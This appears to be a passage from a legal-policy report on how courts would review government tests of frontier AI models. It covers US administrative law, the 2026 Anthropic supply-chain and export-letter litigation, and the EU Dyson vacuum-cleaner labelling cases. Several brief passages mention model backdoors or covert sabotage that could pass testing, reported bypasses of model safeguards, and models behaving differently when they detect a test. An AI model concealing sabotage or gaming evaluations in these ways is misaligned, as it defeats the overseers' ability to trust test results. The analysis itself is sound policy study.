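In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by their theoretical speed in millions of operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit. According to *Legal Considerations*, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American computer makers. In 1997 Congress slowed these increases by requiring a 180-day wait before a higher limit could take effect for certain countries.

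Eventually the unit itself became obsolete because it measured the theoretical peak performance of one machine, while buyers could link many cheap machines together. The controls were ineffective at best for several years before the government replaced the unit in 2006.

Compute thresholds for AI could fail in both ways. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ training operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An agency with the power to raise the threshold could deal with that. But developers can derive a small, capable model from a large one at a fraction of the cost, and no compute threshold would reliably separate such a model from a harmless one of the same size. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce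 Department's AI testing body, maintain and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Whether that definition would be legally binding depends on how Congress worded the instruction.

### Who decides what a term means

Until 2024, a court that found a statute unclear had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable. This was known as *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to decide all relevant questions of law, and that an unclear word does not show that Congress wanted the agency to choose its meaning. Judges may still learn from the agency's view, but they must find the best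 reading themselves.

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left the choice to the agency. The Supreme Court cited a law that requires companies to report nuclear defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations". When Congress delegates a definition like this, a court checks that the agency stayed within the limits of its power, then applies the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. The EPA successfully defended its toxicity tests under that standard.

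Justice Kagan warned in dissent that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding what rules constrain AI development. *Legal Considerations* argues that she probably overstates the change, because Congress can still delegate expressly. It uses a dispute over motors to show what may happen when Congress does not delegate expressly.

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act lets the Department of Energy set efficiency standards and testing requirements for "small electric motors", but its definition of that term does not settle every case. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was too powerful to be "small". In 2011 a federal court found the Act ambiguous on this point and upheld the rule under *Chevron* because it considered the department's reading reasonable.

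Today the department could argue that its power to set standards implies a power to define what they cover. According to the paper, this argument would be less likely to succeed than the *Chevron* argument was. If it failed, the judge would compare the two definitions and choose the one more faithful to the Act. The department's expertise would count only as far as it persuaded the judge.

Suppose Congress ordered safety tests for "highly capable" models without saying who decides which models qualify. An agency's finding that a model solved 23% of the tasks in a benchmark would be a finding of fact, and courts would still defer to it. But its view that 20% was enough to qualify would be an interpretation of the statute. The agency could argue that such a loose phrase leaves it some discretion, as words like "reasonable" often do, but a judge would decide whether it does.

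An express delegation can also be too narrow. *Legal Considerations* points out that if Congress authorised an agency to update a compute threshold, the agency might not be able to switch to another measure when computing power stopped being a good one. It would then have the same problem of an obsolete unit that the supercomputer regulators had, but without their power to replace it.

### Can the executive require testing without a new statute?

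Under the major questions doctrine, courts will not accept that an agency has authority over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly granted it. The Supreme Court first used that name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants.

Ball and Frazier's review of existing statutes shows how hard it would be to find that authorisation for mandatory testing of AI models. The Defense Production Act was the closest candidate, since President Biden had used it for AI in 2023. Its first title lets the president make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work, and its third offers incentives such as loan guarantees for producing critical goods. Neither covers an order to hand over a model for vetting. Its seventh title lets the government gather information from industry, including by inspecting books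 and property, but Ball and Frazier read these as supporting powers for tasks such as finding weak points in supply chains. They thought the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 would need even more strained readings.

The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision in *Learning Resources v. Trump* supports their caution about the emergency powers law. The Court held that the president's power under the law to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, despite the government's argument that it should not apply to foreign affairs.

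The government has stronger powers over exports, which it used against Anthropic in June 2026. These let it control who may receive a model, but don't give it a general power to make developers test one. Ball and Frazier therefore proposed a voluntary system in which developers would give CAISI a model two or three weeks before release. If tests revealed a serious threat to computer networks, the government's cybersecurity agency could use an existing emergency fund to help potential victims prepare. This would need no new statute, but a developer could refuse to take part.

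The doctrine could also limit an agency acting under a new statute. *Legal Considerations* imagines a licensing law that lets the Commerce Department define the "technical conditions" for covered models. For ten years the department uses a compute threshold. Then someone invents a kind of AI that needs little computing power, and the department adds a capability test to cover it. A sceptical court might find that the original wording does not clearly authorise the department to license a new and valuable class of products, particularly on less objective criteria. An objective measure would be easier to defend here because it would leave the agency less room to expand its own authority.

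### How much can Congress hand over?

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to legislate. When it lets an agency make rules, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court kept this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Several justices had earlier shown interest in a stricter test, which an open-ended power to define "frontier model" might have failed.

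That case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much telecommunications companies must pay into the fund. The statute describes the services as an "evolving level" that the FCC sets periodically as technology advances. The challengers said this let the FCC redefine the programme as it wished. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, disagreed because the FCC could subsidise only services that were essential, widely used and affordable, and only for the groups that Congress had named.

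The challengers also wanted a numerical cap on what the FCC could collect. Kagan answered that a statute can contain a number and still leave an agency almost unlimited power, and that verbal conditions can restrict it tightly. By the same reasoning, Congress would not have to put a number, such as 10²⁶ operations or a benchmark score, into an AI statute. It could tell an agency to cover models that could materially help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and let the agency choose and update the tests.

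A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog suggests that the majority saw little need for a stricter test because *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine already restrain agencies. But three justices dissented, so Congress would be safer giving more guidance than the current test requires.

### Outside benchmarks and private evaluators

Universities, companies and non-profit groups write many AI benchmarks and revise them when models improve. A federal regulation can adopt an outside standard, but Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that it must name a particular version. If a benchmark's developers replaced half of its tasks, the old version would remain the law until the agency amended its rule. The agency must also make the adopted text reasonably available to those it affects, which would be a problem for a test with secret questions. The agency could avoid both problems by putting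 the testing method, but not the questions, in the regulation.

Congress has more freedom, because a statute can adopt future versions of a standard. American law defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published list. Congress also made a private organisation's toy-safety standard mandatory, including later revisions. A revision takes effect 180 days after the organisation notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the commission finds within 90 days that it doesn't improve safety. The same arrangement could work for an AI benchmark, although 180 days would be too long.

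The commission's veto helps protect the toy law from a constitutional objection. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry, including their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which private parties only made proposals that a government agency could approve, reject or change.

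*Consumers' Research* applied this distinction to a private company that runs the telecommunications fund. Each quarter the company estimates the fund's costs and revenues, and the FCC uses these estimates to calculate what each contributor owes. The Court allowed this because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. The FCC's approval can be tacit, since the resulting rate takes effect if the agency makes no further change within 14 days.

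A private evaluator could test a model and recommend that the government block it. The developer would have a strong objection if the evaluator's verdict automatically became a ban, and a stronger one if a rival developer controlled the evaluator. A ban would be much easier to defend in court if an agency could overrule the evaluator, though the agency would need enough staff to examine the results. Commenting on a plan for mandatory evaluations by CAISI and a network of private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that government assessment could be faster because there are only about five frontier developers.

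### Changing the evidence an agency expects

An agency can also change its demands without amending a rule, by expecting more from each applicant. The Supreme Court considered this in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). To get the FDA's permission to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids, companies had to show that the products were "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA had said in guidance that it did not expect applicants to need long-term studies. It then refused the applications, pointing out that the companies had no randomised trial, long-term study or other reliable evidence that their flavours did more than tobacco-flavoured products to help smokers switch.

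An appeals court held that the FDA had unfairly changed its requirements after the companies applied. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the FDA's guidance had been non-committal about what evidence would be enough and the refusals were consistent with it. If the FDA had changed its position, it would have had to acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and consider how far companies had relied on the old position. The FDA had also told applicants that their marketing plans would be important, but then didn't read them. The Court sent that issue back to the appeals court to decide whether the mistake mattered.

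An agency that licensed AI models could use the same flexibility. Suppose its guidance said that automated tests "may be sufficient" to show that a model could not help with a cyberattack. After a new attack method appeared, the agency could probably refuse an application that lacked tests by human experts. If it had promised that automated tests would be enough, it would have to explain the change and address the harm to developers who had relied on the promise. The agency has this flexibility because the applicant must prove its case. An agency that fined a developer for releasing a model would still have to satisfy the fair-notice rule under which the car-safety agency lost its case over the seat-belt test.

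### What Congress would have to write down

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation that would supply much of the missing authority. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block commercial releases and internal training or use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". It would have to follow "a well-defined administrative process" to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions.

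Congress would need to state the blocking power separately from the power to test. Under the plan that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, evaluation was mandatory but the evaluator could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Power over internal training would also need its own clause, since a court would be unlikely to infer it from a law about products on the market. Other proposals from 2026 contain some of these powers. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. A House bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, but that power would not by itself authorise testing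 before release.

The phrase "unacceptable risk" would probably satisfy the intelligible-principle test, because the outline names the kinds of risk that count. The outline's waiting period is more exposed to the problem in the motor case. Amodei suggested a wait before a model "with significantly greater capabilities" could help to build later models. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed length as 60 to 90 days. If Congress enacted "significantly greater capabilities" without a definition, judges would have to decide how much greater the capabilities had to be, and on which test. Congress could avoid this by adding "as defined by regulations", as it did for nuclear defects, and by letting the agency use any suitable measure of capability or risk.

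Fixed figures would be clearer at first but harder to update. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending (Quartz, 2026). If Congress put those numbers in a statute without letting anyone change them, every update would need another Act of Congress.

To allow faster updates, the statute could require notice and comment on the testing method, then let the agency change tasks and pass marks by publishing them. Developers would still need some warning, so Congress could let the agency require reporting under a new test immediately but make it wait a month or two before using the test to block a release.

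Such a law may not pass soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed.

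## What happened when the United States acted on distrust and on an undisclosed test?

Congress has not yet given any agency a general power to test AI models and block their release, but in 2026 the government used older powers twice against Anthropic. The Department of War (the Defense Department's name since a 2025 executive order) excluded Anthropic from its supply chain because it didn't trust the company. The Commerce Department later required a licence before foreign nationals could use two of Anthropic's models, after someone reported a way to bypass their safeguards. Neither department had published a standard that Anthropic failed to meet.

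### The four-page memorandum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The defence department had granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

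On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on social media that the company was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation on 3 March relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

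The department's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. In his account, the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

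Anthropic sued in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, traces how these claims changed. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the department's prompts and cannot alter or switch off a model once the department has deployed it. On 17 March Michael was still warning that the company could shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he mentioned only the risk in new versions. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left "trust" as the only concern specific to Anthropic.

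The department already had a way to look for tampering. Before using a new Claude model, the department and its cloud providers tested it with prompts that imitated real tasks and compared the answers with earlier baselines and with human responses. The memorandum did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden bias. The government argued in court that a vendor's changes could be hard to detect. That is plausible, since a saboteur would want the model to behave normally during testing, but the government offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate.

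### Arbitrariness, notice and speech

On 27 August, Lin held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious. Applying *State Farm*, she found the department's reasons implausible and contrary to the evidence. The department also appeared not to have considered less intrusive measures, although section 3252 required it to determine that none was reasonably available. One obvious measure was to use the normal procurement process to stop buying Claude.

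Lin also concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael completed his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal version the next day. By contrast, in *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted a decision that an agency had reconsidered for six weeks. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was in charge of research and engineering. The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

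Lin ruled that publicly labelling Anthropic a danger to national security and taking away its right to compete for federal work were together enough to trigger due process protection. Under the *Mathews* balance, Lin found a serious risk of error, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's misunderstanding about backdoors if anyone had asked. The department decided when to deploy new models, so it had no urgent need to act and could have waited for a reply. It also couldn't claim secrecy, because it had filed the whole record on the court's public docket. It should have disclosed its unclassified reasons and let Anthropic answer them, at least in writing, before it acted.

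This part of the decision is the most likely to help a developer that disputes a test. An evaluator can easily misunderstand how a model is deployed or which version it has tested, and the developer can often correct that in a short letter. Lin's reasoning requires only an exchange of documents before the penalty takes effect, not a trial or a second laboratory.

Much of the case rested on the free-speech ruling, which has little to do with evidence about AI models. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly. She relied on Hegseth's post about the company's "arrogance", Trump's description of it as "radical left", and Michael's complaints about the press. The government could have defended itself by proving that it would have done the same without the criticism, but Lin found that it had not proved this. Even an accurate test showing that Claude was risky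 would not have been a defence if the government would have ignored the result had Anthropic not made its public statements.

The speech and due process rulings also supported the widest relief. Courts cannot review a president's order for arbitrariness, and Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. But she ruled against the agencies that had cut off Anthropic on his instructions, because they had violated its constitutional rights. Without the hostile posts, Anthropic could still have challenged the designation over the lack of notice, the statute's definition and the weak explanation, but it would have had much less evidence of pretext.

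Lin entered final judgment and vacated the designation the same day, as the lawyers Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) reported. The judgment did not require the department to use Claude, and the department could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The opposite result in Washington

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under that Act, so Anthropic had to bring a second case there.

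On 8 April the court refused to suspend this designation while it considered the case. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial management of the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Katsas and Rao questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the two judges ruled for the department, and Judge Henderson dissented.

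Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), found "ample support" for the exclusion. Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The department was also unsure whether the model would perform as needed, because of a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. The due process claim failed because the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair chance to contest them. The speech claim failed because, in the majority's view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

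The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while the 2018 Act covers "any person" who may "manipulate" one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority did not read "manipulate" as requiring a bad motive. Henderson thought Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply chain risk merely for being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department considers too restrictive.

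The 2018 Act also lets an agency delay notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Section 3252 has no comparable notice procedure, so Lin applied the constitutional rule directly.

But the judges also assessed similar facts differently. The refusals the government cited in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive had told the department that the company did not object to the overseas operation. Katsas considered the department's uncertainty about how the model would perform to be evidence of risk in itself.

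Much of this disagreement comes from how far the judges deferred to the department. CCIA notes that the majority gave it "more deference" because the decision involved a national security assessment. Lin accepted that she owed deference too, but still required an articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Courts have long been reluctant to overrule military judgments, but the Supreme Court said in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that national security does not justify "abdication of the judicial role".

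The government had a reasonable practical concern. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the department, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. If a model refuses a task during an operation, the commander has a problem whatever the developer's motive. That is a good reason to buy a different model, but a weaker reason to label the developer a security risk and keep other contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

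On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had also appealed against the temporary injunction that Lin issued in March. When she gave her final ruling, that appeal was on hold pending the D.C. Circuit's decision.

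Neither case shows how a court would treat a measured disposition, because Michael's memorandum was mainly a judgment about the company. The refusals in the D.C. case are closer to evidence of a disposition, since they concern what Claude does when someone asks it for help, but a few incidents do not show how often it refuses. The department could have given the government version of Claude 500 representative military tasks and counted the refusals. Another laboratory could have repeated the count, and either court could have examined it. A refusal rate measured this way would be fairly easy to defend, even though it is a disposition. Covert sabotage would be much harder to measure, because a model that someone had tampered with might pass all 500 tasks.

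### The Commerce Department's letter

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June raised a different concern. Anthropic said the reported bypass prompted it. If so, the department was worried about what Claude Fable 5 could do for a foreign user who got past the safeguards. An official blamed the company's own reaction, which would mean distrust played a part here as well.

Export-control regulations allow the department to impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. In August 2022 it used such a letter to restrict the chipmaker Nvidia's sales of two advanced chips to China. Six weeks later the department published a rule that defined the restricted chips by their measured performance. Other manufacturers could then compare their products with the limits, and Nvidia could design chips that fell below them.

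Anthropic had no such published limit. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, so a bypass alone would not have been enough to define a limit. A useful standard would specify how much skill and time a bypass must require, and how much dangerous help the model may then give beyond what people can get elsewhere. Without those details, Anthropic couldn't know what repair would be enough, and nobody could check whether the department would treat a rival's model the same way.

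If the ordinary rules of review had applied, the letter would have been vulnerable. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. A court reviewing the letter for arbitrariness would have looked for a record of what the testers did, what the model produced and why the department restricted all foreign access instead of, for example, ordering a repair within a week. The letter was criticized as arbitrary, even though it was apparently based on a capability that someone could have tested and documented.

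### How export law limits review

The department's power to require export licences comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under section 4821(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, functions exercised under the relevant part of that Act "shall not be subject to" most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The excluded provisions include the duty to consult the public on new rules and sections 701 to 706, which provide for judicial review. A company therefore cannot use section 706 to argue that a licensing decision was arbitrary, even if the evidence for the decision was poor.

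Constitutional claims remain possible. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a former CIA employee could not challenge his dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the law left such decisions to the agency's director. The Court still let him bring constitutional claims, since Congress had not clearly excluded them. Lin's reasoning on notice could therefore apply to a Commerce Department letter, but her reasoning on arbitrariness could not.

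But the due process claim would have been harder for Anthropic to win in June than in the designation cases. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), government examiners judged a shipment of imported tea to be below the legal standard. The importer complained that he had received no hearing, but the Supreme Court replied that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic could answer that the letter had destroyed its domestic business too, because it had to switch the models off for everyone. The government would probably say that the letter didn't require a complete shutdown, which resulted from how the company identified its customers.

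The tea law had one advantage over the June letter: a merchant could compare a shipment with the standard before buying it. The government kept physical samples of the minimum standard at customs houses and sold duplicates to importers at cost.

When ordinary review is unavailable, a company can also argue that the department went beyond its statutory powers, but it must show that the department violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Courts rarely accept this argument, and the Supreme Court in 2025 described such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". In 2022 the D.C. Circuit considered one from Changji Esquel, a Chinese yarn maker that the department had put on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the Act did not allow listings for human rights abuses, but the court thought it unlikely to succeed.

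Anthropic would have had a better argument than most companies, because it is unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the Commerce Department told a cloud-computing provider that selling computing capacity was not in itself an export, since the provider did not send the customer any software or technology. Anthropic's customers likewise receive answers to their prompts but never a copy of the model. The department could reply that some answers contain controlled technology, such as help with a weapon, and that the Act also lets it restrict Americans' support for certain foreign weapons programmes and intelligence services. Those powers might justify blocking particular users or topics, but it would be harder to use them to block every foreign national, even for ordinary tasks.

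### The withdrawal and the customer's lawsuit

The department later withdrew the licence requirement. The letter had also led to a lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers.

A customer is in a worse legal position than the developer. It can show harm, because it lost a tool it was using. But in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that patients had no due process right to a hearing when the government stopped paying for care at their nursing home, even though they would have to move. The government had acted against the home, and the patients' loss was indirect. By the same reasoning, a law firm or software company that loses access to a model has no right to be heard before the government restricts the developer. Section 706 is also unavailable, so the customer has to rely mainly on the argument that the department exceeded its powers.

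Withdrawing a restriction creates a further obstacle to review, because federal courts do not decide disputes that are over. But the government cannot always end a case by reversing its decision. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the No Fly List and promised not to put him back on the basis of the information they then had. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for similar conduct. A department that withdrew a letter about an AI model without saying what standard it would apply next time would have the same difficulty ending a case. The case would be more likely to end if the department said that the developer had repaired a particular fault and that no similar restriction would follow.

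### A classified score and an export letter

The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI could lead to a similar dispute. Its clause against mandatory licensing would not remove the Commerce Department's existing powers under the Export Control Reform Act. If a model scored above the threshold on the order's classified benchmark and its developer refused to delay the release, the department might try to require a licence for foreign users.

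That combination would be very difficult to challenge. Section 4821 would prevent a court from reviewing whether the score justified the restriction. Even if due process applied, *Ralls*, the wind-farm case, would not give the developer access to the classified tasks. A company may therefore have almost nothing to contest in court, even when the capability test is objective and the government can repeat it.

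If officials punished companies that stayed out of the testing framework, a developer might do better by challenging the framework itself. Agencies usually argue that a voluntary scheme has no legal consequences for a court to review. The Department of War made a similar argument about Hegseth's social media post, saying he had no authority to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the post as a final agency action anyway, because Hegseth had demanded immediate compliance and the department could enforce the ban by quietly denying contracts to companies that disobeyed. A developer would need similar evidence about the testing framework, such as an official's warning that companies would lose government work if they refused the test.

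## How closely do European Union courts check the tests behind a rule?

EU judges defer to an institution's scientific choices, but they check whether it considered everything relevant, and they have struck down rules because of one overlooked fact. They do not defer on whether the institution stayed within the powers the legislature gave it. They struck down a labelling scheme for vacuum cleaners on that ground because its test did not show how the machines perform when people use them.

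Companies usually bring these challenges in the General Court. The Court of Justice then hears appeals on points of law.

### What counts as a manifest error

When an institution must weigh complex scientific, technical or economic facts, the courts look for a manifest error of assessment. They may not replace the institution's judgment with their own, so a company must show more than disagreement among experts.

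In 1998 the Council, which represents the national governments, withdrew permission to use the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed. Farmers had used it to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, pointed out that the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk.

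In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the General Court (then called the Court of First Instance) upheld the ban. It held that an institution may act before a danger is proven, but not on mere conjecture. The institution needs a scientific risk assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow, from experts whose work meets standards of excellence, independence and transparency. It may reject its experts' conclusion, as the Council did, but its reasons must be at least as scientifically sound as theirs. The Council met that requirement by relying on parts of the committee's own analysis and on reports from other expert bodies.

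In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusions drawn from it. The Commission had blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for drinks cartons, and Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. It predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to push customers into buying Sidel's machines. The lower court had made these checks and found the Commission's forecasts poorly supported.

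The Court added that the quality of evidence matters particularly when an institution predicts a long and uncertain chain of events. US courts, by contrast, tend to defer most to an agency's predictions at the frontiers of science. *Tetra Laval* concerned an order against named companies, but EU courts have since applied its checks to many other technical decisions. If the Commission decided that an AI model could contribute to a disaster, judges could ask whether the Commission had left out contrary test results, and whether the model's success in staged exercises supported a conclusion about real attacks.

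### The empty vacuum cleaner

A 2010 directive set up energy labels to help people choose products that consume less energy "during use". It left the details for each type of product to the Commission. In May 2013 the Commission adopted a regulation that made labels compulsory for vacuum cleaners from September 2014. Laboratories would test each machine with an empty dust receptacle.

A vacuum cleaner with a bag loses suction as the bag fills. Dyson said its bagless cyclonic machines perform equally well empty or loaded with dust. It complained that the test overstated how well its competitors' machines performed and misled buyers, and it asked the General Court to annul the regulation.

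The Commission replied that no test with a loaded receptacle was reproducible. Dyson pointed to a loaded test published by Cenelec, the European standards body for electrical products. *Dyson's action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling* (2015), from the General Court of the European Union, reports that Dyson lost because it had not shown that different laboratories would get the same results from a single sample. The judges therefore found no manifest error in the Commission's choice.

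The Court of Justice set that ruling aside in its *Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber) of 11 May 2017*. The General Court had stated that Dyson relied on one laboratory test, but Dyson had referred to tests in several laboratories. Dyson had also submitted a report from an accredited laboratory and a statement from an employee who helped develop the Cenelec method. The General Court had not explained why this evidence was insufficient, or why only a "circular" test, in which several laboratories test the same sample, could prove reproducibility.

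The General Court had also misread Dyson's complaint as an allegation of manifest error. Dyson had argued that the Commission lacked the power to adopt a test that used empty vacuum cleaners, because the legislature had required information about energy consumption during use. Under the EU treaties, the legislature must decide the essential elements of a law, and the Commission cannot depart from them when filling in the details. Judges do not defer to the Commission's technical expertise when deciding whether it has done so.

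The Court of Justice held that "during use" was an essential element and referred to actual conditions of use. The Commission therefore had to choose a method "as close as possible to actual conditions of use", with some dust in the receptacle. But it also had to consider scientific validity and accuracy. The Court sent the case back because nobody had properly established whether a test with dust in the receptacle was reproducible.

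The Commission now argued that Cenelec had been free to choose any method, and that its studies all showed that only tests with an empty receptacle gave comparable results between laboratories. Dyson answered that the Commission had itself accepted a test with a loaded receptacle in another regulation, on the durability of vacuum cleaner motors.

In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the General Court did not resolve that dispute. It held that a lawful test had to use a receptacle containing some dust and produce scientifically valid results. The Commission's test used an empty receptacle, so the court did not need to consider whether the results were valid. The court added that if no test with dust in the receptacle was valid, the Commission could have proposed that the legislature amend the directive. It annulled the entire regulation because all the information on the label depended on the test.

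This reading of the 2017 judgment is open to question. If testing with an empty receptacle was enough to make the regulation unlawful, the Court of Justice had little reason to send the case back to find out whether a test with a loaded one was reproducible. The General Court later described the task as balancing realistic conditions against scientific validity. That approach would give a regulator more room to defend a compromise than two separate conditions would.

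The ground on which Dyson won still matters to anyone challenging a test, because it affected what Dyson had to prove. To establish a manifest error, Dyson had to prove that a better test existed, but to establish that the Commission had exceeded its powers, it had to show only that the chosen test departed from the directive. The case took five years, and the labels came into use in the meantime because suing does not automatically suspend an EU measure. If a challenge to an AI rule took that long, the developer's model could be obsolete before the court ruled.

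### Why the loaded test was hard to repeat

Dyson then claimed €176.1 million in damages. To win, it had to show a "sufficiently serious" breach of EU law, so the General Court (2021) finally examined the loaded test in detail and found that the Commission had good reasons to doubt it.

The Cenelec method fed dust into a machine until an indicator signalled that the receptacle was full, the pressure measured inside the machine fell by 40%, or the dust reached 100 grams per litre of the receptacle's usable volume. Loading might stop early for one machine because its indicator came on, while another received the full 100 grams per litre. The test could show how dust affected each machine, but it did not compare machines fairly because they might contain different amounts of dust.

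The experts who wrote the standards had discussed these problems for years. They also worried that future machines might be designed to change their electricity use during a dust test. In 2004 the Commission had asked Cenelec for methods that would stop vacuum cleaners being programmed to recognise a test and react to it. AI evaluators face the same difficulty if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

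Later evidence supported the Commission's doubts. In a 2019 study, Cenelec sent machines round several laboratories and found that results became less reproducible as the amount of dust increased. A review for the Commission that year concluded that the technical uncertainties were still too great to adopt a partly loaded test. The General Court accepted this evidence as confirmation that the problem was real, though it could not have used it to justify the 2013 regulation retrospectively.

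The judges concluded that a reasonably careful authority could have chosen the empty test, even though the directive did not allow it. The Commission also had limited time, because the directive delegated the task to it for five years, with extensions unless the Parliament or the Council objected. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners* (2024) reports that the court rejected Dyson's appeal. The court held that difficulties of interpretation and technical complexity can excuse an institution's error even when the institution has no discretion. A company may therefore get an unlawful test removed and still receive no compensation for the years when it applied.

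### Repeatability against representativeness

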